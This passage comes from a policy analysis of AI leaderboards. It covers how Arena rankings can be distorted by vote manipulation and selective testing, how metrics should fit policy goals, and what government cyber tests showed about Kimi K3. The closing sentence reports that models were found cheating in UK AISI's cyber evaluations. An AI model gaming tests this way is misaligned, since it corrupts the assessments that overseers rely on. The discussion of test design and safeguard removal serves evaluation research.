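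The researchers simulated this with four imaginary models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90 percent of the time on one kind and 20 percent on the other. Halfway through, most of the questions switched from the first kind to the second. When the researchers retired D at that point, B and C ranked higher than they should have, and A and D ranked lower. In another simulation, they compared each of seven models with only certain others, and the four weakest came out in the wrong order.

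These simulations show how retiring models could distort the ranking, but they don't measure how much it has. In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly but did not address the statistical argument.

### How many votes does it take?

People can also distort the ranking by voting dishonestly, because a determined voter can often work out which model wrote an answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), which Arena's founders Angelopoulos and Chiang wrote with outside security researchers, estimated that moving a high-ranked model up or down by one place would take fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving it by up to four places would rarely take more than 5,000. Low-ranked models were easier to move. One needed 381 votes to climb four places, while the model in fifth place needed 3,127. An attacker would have to go through many more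 battles than the number of votes needed, because the target model appears in only some of them, and this extra activity gives Arena a chance to notice the attack.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how many honest votes one would have to remove to change the leader. In an older set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough. In those two votes, one version of GPT-4 had unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, it overtook another version of GPT-4 and came first. On an early version of the WebDev board, removing 18 of 10,501 votes changed the leader.

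The finding is less serious than it sounds, because the two leaders were versions of the same model with almost equal scores, and the researchers had searched for the most influential votes. By the same test, removing 17 of 109,892 basketball results would change the top team in a set of NBA data, yet basketball scores still have meaning. First place is almost meaningless, however, when the second model is close behind. A wide gap is much harder to reverse, and the leaderboards of 2026 have far more votes.

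Huang and colleagues found the ranking harder to change on MT-bench, a set of 80 designed questions with expert judges. They had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7 percent, to change the leader. They suggested that the expert judges and careful questions made the ranking more robust. But MT-bench also compared only six models, so the gaps between them may have been wider.

Careless voters can distort the ranking too. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing a tenth of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

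The most recent study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), used Arena data to test three kinds of manipulation: casting insincere votes, choosing which models to enter and choosing which prompts to ask. All three could move models substantially in the ranking at fairly low cost. The study used a smaller dataset than Arena's full one, assumed in its main results that an attacker could identify the models, and for ethical reasons did not try to move the live rankings. Like the earlier estimates, its results show what an attacker could do but are not evidence that anyone has done it. But a few thousand votes would cost a government or a large company very little, and the incentive to buy them grows as officials give the ranking more weight.

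### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena has changed its rules since the Llama 4 episode. The table sets the main problems beside its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026.

| Problem | Current rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The ranked model differs from the released one | A developer that launches a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Arena removes the score if it isn't. | Arena has to detect the difference |
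| A lucky score among several variants | The score is "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release | How many votes are enough |
| A developer releases the variant that voters liked best | All developers may test several variants, and Arena shares the results only with them | How many variants each developer tested, and how they scored |
| Unequal access to users' questions | Arena shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models | Developers who test more receive more |
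| Unannounced retirement | Arena keeps a public list of retired models | Old scores still depend on old questions |

The rule on identical versions directly addresses what Meta did. The rule on preliminary scores should remove most of the luck, but the policy doesn't give the details that determine how fast. In 2025 Arena promised to wait for 2,000 new votes, but only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule covers every model that went through anonymous testing, but it doesn't specify a number of new votes. If Arena keeps the old votes in the calculation, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce a lucky gain of 13 points to about 8.

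Arena has not adopted the limit on private variants that Singh's team recommended, or the full disclosure that they and Willison wanted. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model during testing, and Arena allows up to 80 percent of battles to include an unreleased model. Arena corrects for models that appear rarely by reweighting votes, but this can't supply votes on new questions for a model that no longer appears in battles.

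### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

Arena has a financial reason to keep the large laboratories happy. It began selling them evaluations in September 2025, and revenue from this service more than tripled between December and June, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so a dissatisfied laboratory could presumably cut its spending quickly. Angelopoulos said Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies such as Scale AI and Mercor, which sell human feedback that developers use to improve their models. Arena therefore sells laboratories information about what its users like, and also ranks the laboratories' models by how much those users like them. It has little competition, since Yupp, the only other startup of its kind, closed in March 2026.

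TechCrunch asked Arena's founders on its *Equity* podcast whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was a conflict of interest. It described the ranked companies as Arena's "backers", but "customers" would be more accurate. The investors SiliconANGLE listed for the January 2026 funding round were venture capital firms and the University of California's asset manager, not AI laboratories.

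Arena's founders respond that it has "structural neutrality", and according to its policy page, anyone can audit the leaderboard with the public code and data. Outsiders can use these to check the arithmetic, but if Arena still removes private-test battles from its public datasets, as it did in 2025, they can't check how it handles those tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* does not accuse Arena of falsifying votes, and the unequal treatment it describes began before the paid service existed. The conflict of interest is therefore a good reason to want more disclosure, but it isn't evidence that Arena has sold anyone a better rank.

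### Accuracy and relevance

Arena could fix most of these faults by publishing every variant's score, limiting how many variants each developer may test, checking voters more strictly and bringing retired models back for occasional battles. Some of these changes would drive away visitors or customers, but few are technically difficult. The ranking would then measure more accurately what Arena's users prefer, but it still wouldn't measure whether a model can break into a power company's network.

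The reverse mistake is to conclude that a model is less of a threat because its ranking was inflated. Suppose a Chinese laboratory turned out to have tested 50 variants and published only the luckiest score. That discovery would lower the estimate of how much people like the model's answers, but it would not change the model's ability to find flaws in software, which would still be unmeasured.

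## How does the right metric depend on the policy goal?

A metric is good or bad only for a particular decision. A ministry choosing a chatbot to draft replies to letters could sensibly begin with Arena's text board, because it records which answers people like. It would be a poor basis for deciding whether a company may publish the weights of a model that might help someone attack a power grid. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) applies this principle to regulators. It rejects any universal accuracy threshold and asks assessors to justify the evidence they require by the claim at issue, the harm an error would do, whether that harm is reversible, and the alternatives.

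Alina Polyakova of the Center for European Policy Analysis included Arena's leaderboards in an August 2026 commentary on the AI race, but concluded that the winner "depends on what you measure". She put the United States ahead in capability and capital, China in cost and industrial capacity, and Ukraine in battlefield use. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* identifies five races between the United States and China, and finds the United States much weaker at putting AI to use than at inventing it.

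The table matches four policy goals with the evidence each one needs.

| Policy goal | Question | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stop misuse | Can an attacker do serious harm with this model that they couldn't do without it? | A test against a fixed threshold, such as completing an attack on a simulated network, or an uplift study |
| Gain military advantage | Do forces that use the AI beat a capable opponent more often? | A positional measure, such as results against a live opponent with and without the AI |
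| Spread AI through the economy | Who uses AI, for which tasks, and what do they gain? | Adoption, cost per completed task, reliability and productivity |
| Decide on chip export controls | How much later will the rival reach a given capability because of the controls, and does the delay matter? | Capability lag in months on that capability, compared with an estimate of the lag without controls |

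An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. It comes closest to measuring the risk of misuse because it tests what an attacker gains from the model rather than what the model knows. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that random assignment can show that access to AI caused a difference, but not that the result holds for other people, tasks or versions of the system. A trial of students using last year's model is therefore weak evidence of how much this year's model would help trained saboteurs.

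A country's best model may be the wrong thing to measure for the economic goal. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes China's "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and government services. China's top models trail the American ones, but a hospital can use a model that is several months old.

Export controls are a means to one of the other goals, so officials have to choose the goal before the metric. They have often skipped that step. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little agreement on what the goal of these export controls is". Many people in Washington could support a policy because it would hurt China, without saying how they would know whether it had worked.

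### Meek and mighty metrics

The choice of metric also affects whether a lead appears to last. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically with two imaginary developers. The frontier developer spends more on computing power every year, while the other keeps its budget fixed. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better training methods, so even the fixed budget buys more "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for those improvements) each year.

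In one of the paper's projections, the fixed budget buys about 3.8 times as much effective compute each year. The frontier developer also triples its spending annually, so its effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. After ten years, it has 59,000 times as much as the competitor with the fixed budget.

Whether that leaves a gap in performance depends on how performance P rises with effective compute C. Fogelson and colleagues assume only that P is smooth and never falls as C grows. They call a metric "meek" if, for any two growth rates b > a > 1 and any starting amount C₀,

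lim (t → ∞) [P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)] = 0

Here t is time, bᵗC₀ is the frontier developer's effective compute and aᵗC₀ is the other developer's. On a meek metric, the gap in performance eventually shrinks to zero, even though the gap in compute keeps growing. On a "mighty" metric, a gap persists and may stay constant or widen. The names come from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, which predicted that "meek" models with small budgets would inherit the earth.

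The paper proves that every bounded metric is meek. A bounded metric is one with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. As the frontier developer's score nears the ceiling, it has less room to improve. The other developer's score rises more slowly towards the same ceiling, so the gap between them must vanish. The proof doesn't depend on what the questions are about, so it applies to a test of bomb-making knowledge as much as to one of school history. Convergence on a percentage scale is therefore partly a result of using that scale.

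An unbounded metric, such as the length of task a model can complete, has no ceiling. It can still be meek if it grows slowly enough, and the dividing line is the logarithm of the logarithm of C. Provided the metric's growth is reasonably regular, it is meek if and only if

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

We can see why the line falls there by taking the logarithm of each developer's effective compute, which gives t log b + log C₀ and t log a + log C₀. At the growth rates above, the difference between them grows by about 1.1 a year, so a metric that follows log C is mighty. If we take the logarithm again, the difference approaches a constant, about 0.6 in this case, because the ratio of the two expressions approaches log b / log a. The gap in a metric that follows log log C therefore settles at a fixed size, and the gap in any metric that grows more slowly shrinks toward zero.

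Very few useful measures grow as slowly as log log C, which would rise by only 0.69 if effective compute (C) went from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ operations. So officials can usually just ask whether the measure has a ceiling. The gap will eventually close if it does, and will probably last if it doesn't.

### The chess example

Two measures of the same ability can fall on opposite sides of this line. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion. A chess program's win rate against humans can't exceed 100 percent, so more computing power soon stops raising it. But the strongest programs can keep improving against one another, and their strength in the Bradley-Terry model need not have a ceiling. In studies of several board games, Elo ratings, which are the logarithm of Bradley-Terry strength, rose in step with the logarithm of training compute. Both scales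 are therefore mighty over the range in those studies.

Suppose the human champion has a rating of 2,800, a phone program 3,400 and a program on a supercomputer 3,800. If there were no draws, the phone would beat the champion 97 percent of the time. The supercomputer would beat the champion 99.7 percent of the time and the phone 91 percent of the time. A player who only wants to defeat the champion therefore has little reason to pay for the supercomputer, but one whose opponent has the phone has a very good reason to.

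A measure can also behave differently depending on which resource grows. In board-game experiments that the paper cites, Elo rose with training compute but levelled off when programs got more computing time during play, even though the definition of Elo imposes no such limit.

The paper's examples are games, so applying it to Arena is an inference. Arena scores, like chess ratings, have no formal ceiling, but they depend on a person's judgment of which model won rather than on fixed rules. Once two models both answer a prompt as well as the voter can judge, further improvement wins no more votes. The gap in Arena points could then close while the models grew further apart in abilities that voters can't check.

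There is little sign of this so far, since the American lead on Arena widened between early 2025 and early 2026. Nobody has shown that Arena is a meek metric, though it could become one.

### Small errors and long tasks

A difference in reliability between two models can also look much larger on a test of whole tasks than on a test of single steps. Suppose a task has 32 steps, the steps succeed or fail independently, and one mistake ruins the task. A model that gets each step right with probability 95 percent completes the task with probability 0.95³², or about 19 percent. A model that gets each step right with probability 99 percent completes it with probability 0.99³², or about 72 percent. The gap between the models is 4 percentage points on single steps and about 53 on the whole task.

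One can also fix the success rate and ask how long a task the model can manage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the formula for the number of steps H at which a model with per-step accuracy p still succeeds with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with an error rate of 1 percent per step can complete a task of about 69 steps with a 50 percent success rate. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, it can complete about 693 steps. The score on single steps rises by less than one point, from 99 to 99.9 percent, but the task can be ten times as long. The required success rate matters just as much. If a mission must succeed 99 percent of the time, the model with the 0.1 percent error rate can manage only about 10 steps.

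Fogelson and colleagues estimate from published scaling laws that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much effective compute. At that rate, cutting errors to a tenth would take about three million times as much. In their projection, the frontier developer would reach that level in about six years and the developer with the fixed budget in about eleven.

Real models break the formula's assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. Almost all the models did the first step nearly perfectly, but even the best one tested, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that write out their reasoning before answering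 did not. A model that notices and repairs its own mistakes can also do better than the formula predicts. The formula is therefore a good reason to distrust small differences on short tests, but it can't replace a test of the long task.

The research group METR runs the best-known test of this kind. It measures the length, in hours of human work, of the software tasks that models complete half the time. Fogelson and colleagues extended METR's trend for the frontier, assuming that this length doubles every seven months. They assumed that the developer with the fixed budget follows the same path at 55 percent of the speed. The figures below come from the formulas in their appendix.

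| Years after GPT-4's release | Task length at 50% success, frontier model | Task length at 50% success, fixed-budget model | Success on four-hour tasks, frontier model | Success on four-hour tasks, fixed-budget model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% |

Between the fifth year and the tenth, the same assumed progress shrinks the gap on four-hour tasks from 46 points to 8 and widens the gap in task length from 35 hours to about 14,000. An official who cares about an attack that takes four hours of skilled work should therefore expect cheap models to catch up, while one who cares about running the longest possible projects should expect the frontier developer to stay ahead.

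The researchers call these curves stylised estimates rather than forecasts. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) has since described the measure itself, METR's time horizon, as saturated. Tasks can in principle be any length, but any actual set has a longest task, so evaluators must keep writing longer ones to keep the measure unbounded.

### Thresholds and leads

The risk of misuse often depends on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, further improvement may add little to the danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a policy based on this idea, in which a company or regulator names a "tripwire" capability in advance and requires costly safeguards only for models that reach it. The right metric for this policy is a yes-or-no result on a demanding test.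 A model's rank is irrelevant, since even the tenth-best model may be over the threshold, or the best may be under it.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls such thresholds "fixed-capability targets" and contrasts them with "frontier targets", which concern the best systems at any given time. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly. According to Toner, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

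If so, a lag between the frontier and everyone else only gives defenders time to prepare. Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", in which governments know what attackers will soon be able to do. They might help infrastructure operators improve security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) describes a similar "governance window" in which only a few large organisations have the strongest models and regulators can concentrate on them. On this view, the value of a six-month lag depends on what defenders do during it.

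The buffer can also be shorter than it looks. Toner warns that progress may be too fast for defenders, or that a new technique may suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Epoch AI adds that testing before release can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities if the model improves with practice, and that a task that needs too much computing power today may soon be feasible. Testers should therefore report how much time and money they spent on a threshold test, since a model that fails on a small budget might succeed on a large one.

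Combat and cyber conflict may be positional contests, in which only rank against the rival matters. If an attacker's model finds a flaw two days before the defender's model does, the defender gains little from both models eventually finding 99 percent of flaws. Gundlach and colleagues accept that their prediction of convergence may fail in such settings, which they compare to a running race, where a small difference in speed can decide the winner.

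Small advantages can also add up. A side with a 56 percent chance of winning each encounter would have about an 89 percent chance of winning most of 101 independent encounters. Real encounters aren't independent, because each side learns from the last one. The American model's expected share of Arena votes in March 2026 also happened to be 56 percent, but no evidence connects vote share to success in combat.

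Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the strongest case that a lead is decisive. It argues that a government could take only weeks to deploy a new capability for finding software flaws or coordinating drones. If a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds and combines such flaws on its own. The claim that deployment could take only weeks needs evidence, because armed forces seldom adopt anything that fast and Anthropic would profit from tighter limits on its Chinese competitors.

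Critics object mainly to the idea that one lead could settle the whole rivalry. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development is continuous and has no finish line or single threshold that confers total power. Arbel and Tokson similarly argue in Lawfare that only pre-emptive conquest would end an AI arms race. These are good objections to the idea of a permanent victory, but they don't rule out that a lead of a few months could decide a particular battle or break-in.

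The same technology can raise both kinds of problem. A criminal gang that wants to extort a hospital needs a model good enough to get past that hospital's defences, so officials would need to test whether a model reaches that threshold. A foreign intelligence service that wants to stay hidden in a well-defended network has to keep outperforming the people looking for it, so officials would need to test the model against live defenders.

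Not every kind of misuse depends on crossing a threshold. Fogelson and colleagues note that the number of targets an attacker can reach and the speed of an attack may have no ceiling. Suppose defenders improve from blocking 99 percent of attacks to blocking 99.9 percent, while automation raises the number of attacks from 1,000 to 100,000. The number of successful attacks, which is what a hospital network would care about, rises from 10 to 100 even though the blocking rate has improved.

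### Opposite policies on chips and open weights

The two views lead to different policies on export controls. If a lead is what counts, the United States should limit China's access to advanced chips as much as it can, for as long as it can. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, announced this as American policy. The government had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay a couple of generations ahead, but for certain basic technologies, including advanced chips, it would now keep "as large of a lead as possible". Anthropic wants tighter controls for the same reason, and hopes they could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

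If the danger depends on reaching a capability threshold, export controls can delay it but not prevent it. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that a country under controls will eventually catch up on any bounded measure, provided its effective compute keeps growing exponentially. Controls aimed at a government also do little about small groups. Toner considers export controls useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but a much more realistic way to limit who can build the enormous clusters that train frontier models.

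A third goal can reverse the policy. In May 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, cited the need "to win the AI race" to justify selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. The sales make more sense if winning means getting the world to build on American technology than if it means reserving scarce chips for American laboratories.

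Estimates of China's lag in months don't show whether the gap in capability is growing or shrinking. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Sullivan put the American lead at about six months and credited it largely to chips. A month later, Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Suppose the lag stays at seven months and the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months. The follower's models will always manage tasks half as long as the leader's, so the gap will be 30 minutes when the leader reaches one hour and 50 hours when the leader reaches 100. On a test with a maximum score, the same lag would produce a shrinking gap, falling to almost nothing in percentage points as both countries' models neared the maximum. Officials therefore need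 to know the lag on a specific capability and how useful a delay of that length is.

Two hypothetical cases illustrate the disagreement over open-weight models. In the first, an American company wants to publish a model that is nine months behind the frontier but can carry out serious cyberattacks. Someone concerned only with the lead over China may see little harm, since Chinese labs already have models as good, but someone concerned with thresholds should object strongly. Publishing the weights makes the model available to every criminal gang at once, and as the Carnegie Endowment explains, anyone with the weights can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

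In the other case, the company wants to publish the best model in the world, and careful tests show that it is below every dangerous threshold. The person concerned with thresholds can accept this, but the person concerned with the lead should object, because Chinese developers could study the model, build on it and close the gap. A high leaderboard rank would be a reason for caution here but irrelevant in the first case.

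Pursuing a lead can also make misuse harder to prevent. At the same Harvard event, Sullivan warned of a "race to the bottom" in which neither country takes safety measures for fear of falling behind, The Harvard Crimson reported. Anthropic argues instead that a large American lead would ease the pressure on American companies to release models too quickly. Both arguments are plausible, and which is right probably depends on how secure the leading country feels.

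### Where the theory stops

The theorems describe the long run, which can be many years away. On any meek metric where the models differ at all, the gap must grow before it shrinks. In the projection based on METR's trend, the gap on four-hour tasks peaks in early 2028, nearly five years after GPT-4's release. The timing is sensitive to the assumptions. With one published scaling law, the formula of Gundlach and colleagues has the gap in their measure of prediction error peaking a little over three years after the two developers start out equal. With an older law, the peak comes after about ten years. A government that acted now on the expectation of eventual convergence could be out of office before the gap starts to shrink.

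The data are also limited. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap models had come much closer to the best ones on MMLU-Pro, a test with a maximum score. When they grouped models by number of parameters, a rough proxy for training cost, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow, and they called the evidence inconclusive. The theory predicts convergence on any test with a maximum score, so the MMLU-Pro result can't show that the models have become equally capable of harder work.

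The theory also assumes that improvements in chips and methods reach everyone. But a leading laboratory may keep its best methods secret, and Anthropic argues that more computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments and find better methods sooner. Fogelson and colleagues reply that their result still holds as long as some shared progress continues, although the wait could be much longer. Open-weight releases shorten the wait, because a group that downloads a finished model doesn't need to train its own.

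The theory does not cover positional contests, because a model's rank depends on its rival's ability as well as its own. Even if two models converge in the limit, the one with more compute may be slightly better at every moment before then, and it would win every contract or battle that goes to the better model. Epoch AI makes the same point about markets, where a small gap could let the leading companies take most of the value if customers all choose the best product. When chance affects the outcome, a win rate describes the contest better than rank does, because it measures how often the weaker side succeeds.

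Finally, attack and defence may depend on different skills. One model may be slightly better at finding flaws, which helps attackers, while another is better at writing patches or detecting intruders. Fogelson and colleagues warn that their framework can't show which side benefits when both kinds of model spread. Finding a flaw can take minutes, but a hospital or a water company may need months to install the patch. An official could use evidence that cheap models will soon match today's best at finding flaws to predict when attacks will increase, but not how many will succeed.

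## What did cyber tests show about a model that topped an Arena ranking?

In July 2026 Kimi K3, a model made by the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, took first place on one of Arena's boards. A week later the American and British governments published tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The two results came out too close together for progress in between to explain the difference.

### First place for web pages

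Moonshot released K3 on Thursday 16 July. It topped Arena's Frontend Code board the same day with 1,679 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,631 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,618, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*. K3's predecessor had ranked 18th. By Arena's formula, a 48-point lead means K3 should win only about 57 percent of its votes against Fable 5.

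K3 did less well on the general text board, where it entered the top ten but did not lead. By early September it was twelfth. Moonshot said the model still trailed the strongest proprietary systems overall, according to TechRepublic's *Kimi K3 Beats Claude in Frontend Coding Test*.

The Frontend Code board covers the same kind of work as the WebDev board where GLM-5.2 came second in June. The models plan the work, write the files, run commands and revise the result. According to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, voters then compare the two applications on whether they work as they should, are clear and responsive, and match the request, as well as on design and taste.

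First place is therefore evidence of skill at writing software over many steps, which is closer to what a hacker needs than skill at giving pleasant answers in a chat. But the criteria do not include security, and a voter would probably not notice if the winning application had a flaw that let someone steal its users' passwords.

### The reaction in Washington

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, responded the next day, using the model's Arena ranking as evidence in a dispute about safety law. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that Sacks called the release "concerning". He noted that a Chinese model had topped the Frontend Code board for the first time and was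 "scoring at or near the frontier" on other benchmarks. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, blaming American policy, in particular bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release.

An Axios story went further, under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*. It based this on K3's results on the two Arena boards and on its price, which was 40 percent below that of Claude Opus 4.8, a model K3 had outranked on the text board. In April, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, had estimated that the newest model from China's DeepSeek was about eight months behind the best American systems. Axios suggested that this lead might have collapsed. But CAISI's estimate came from its own assessment, while the new evidence came largely from votes on web pages and chat answers, so some of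 the apparent collapse could be due to the change in measure.

The investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy, and the fund manager Gavin Baker called K3 an "inflection point" that was bad for OpenAI and Anthropic but good for companies that sell chips, power and software, according to TNW's *Trump’s AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows “how you lose the AI race”*. TNW also reported that K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's benchmark index, so its reputation did not depend only on Arena's voters.

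The ranking was relevant to the fear that American companies would lose customers, which was much of what worried Sacks and Axios. A company choosing a model to build websites would want to know that users liked K3's work best. But a headline about "America's AI lead" also suggests that China has caught up in cyber and military uses of AI, and Arena's votes are not evidence of that.

### Can the model develop an exploit?

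On 23 July CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published a joint assessment of K3's cyber capabilities. The first of their two main tests measured how well K3 could develop exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to make the software do what an attacker wants.

They used ExploitBench for this, a public benchmark that Lee and Brumley (2026) had introduced two months earlier in *ExploitBench*. It consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Google's Chrome. V8 is a hard target because billions of devices depend on it and its developers have added many layers of protection. Google offers a $10,000 bounty to the first researcher to submit a working exploit for any flaw of this kind. The model receives a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, so the benchmark measures what the model can do with a known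 flaw, not whether it can find a new one.

Lee and Brumley's main idea is that exploitation is a ladder. Running the faulty code is easy, making the program crash is harder, and gaining control of the program is much harder. It is harder still to get past the sandbox, an internal barrier that limits the damage from a flaw. The top rung is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run code they choose on the target. ExploitBench divides the ladder into 16 capabilities and uses software to check each one automatically, so a model gets no credit for a fluent explanation that might win a vote on Arena. For some capabilities, the software places a random secret number where only a model with that capability could read it.

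In their own experiments, Lee and Brumley gave each model three runs of up to 300 turns on every flaw and counted the best result. For four of the models, the table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each level. Kimi K2.6 is an earlier Moonshot model.

| Level reached | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
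| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 16 |
| Gains some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| Gains some control outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four models would look equally good on a benchmark that counted only the first level, but if it counted only the last, one would look dangerous and the other three harmless. The order of the models also depends on the level, since Gemini 3.1 Pro beats GPT-5.5 on the third but loses to it on the second and fourth.

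K3 scored 32.2 percent overall on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the leading American models, which the two institutes did not name, averaged 76.2 percent. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution, the benchmark's highest level, on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so on 20 on average.

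### Can it carry out a whole attack?

The second test was a cyber range, a simulated computer network used to see how far a model can get through an attack. The range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. The institutes estimate that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens.

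On average K3 reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* is generous in describing this as getting halfway through. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones, which may be a better guide to progress than the step count.

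K3's average also obscures its best attempt, in which it completed the entire attack. That run counts as 32 steps, so the other nine attempts must have stopped at about step 15 on average. The institutes noted that four closed models had already completed the range, the best two in six and seven of their ten attempts. In UK AISI's earlier testing, GPT-5.5 had completed it in three of ten attempts.

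K3 also beat GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model, on both tests. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench to GLM-5.2's 24 percent, and reached step 17 on the range to GLM-5.2's step 11.

### Reassurance or alarm?

Shen wrote that the findings challenged "Washington's brewing anxiety" about Chinese open models. That is a fair reading for someone who cares about the lead over China, because K3 had beaten every American model at building web pages but was far behind the best of them at developing exploits.

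The same document should alarm anyone who cares about capability thresholds. The institutes concluded that K3 could autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Many dentists, town councils and parts suppliers run systems like these. An American model would have succeeded more often, but that makes little difference to the
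victims. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights four days later, after which nobody could withdraw them.

Even a low success rate poses a risk, because an attacker such as a criminal gang can try many targets and needs only a few successes. If K3 succeeds 10 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who attacks ten such networks has about a 65 percent chance of completing the attack on at least one. In practice, failed attempts might alert defenders, and the range has no penalty for setting off alarms.

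The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities. This is the right way to compare what two countries' laboratories can build, and perhaps what their intelligence agencies could use. But the public versions of the American models have those safeguards on, while K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. A criminal with an ordinary account might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses. The institutes published no scores for the American models with safeguards on, so the size of this effect is unknown.

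### How solid are the results?

The two institutes called their results preliminary, and K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests. Still, bad luck is unlikely to explain why K3 failed all 41 tasks at the top of ExploitBench's ladder. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each task would fail all of them only about 1 percent of the time. It is less clear how far the finding extends beyond V8. K3 may do better against software with weaker protection, as its one complete run on the range suggests.

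The result on the range is much less precise. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 percent. Officials can be confident that K3 can complete the attack, but not that it will do so one time in ten.

CAISI also placed K3 on an overall scale of cyber ability, using an approach based on item response theory, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tasks together. The scale uses the same 400-point convention as Arena's, but the two sets of numbers aren't comparable, because CAISI's are based on whether models solved tasks. K3's position also has an unusually wide margin of error, because the institutes estimated it from ExploitBench alone, whereas the other models had taken more tests in more areas.

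The range is easier to attack than a real network because it has no active defenders or defensive software, and its designers built in a path to the goal. Its results therefore support a conclusion about poorly defended companies, but they are little evidence of how a model would do against a well-run bank or a military network, where defenders would try to stop the attack. Some scores could also be too high, because UK AISI reported two days before the K3 assessment that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

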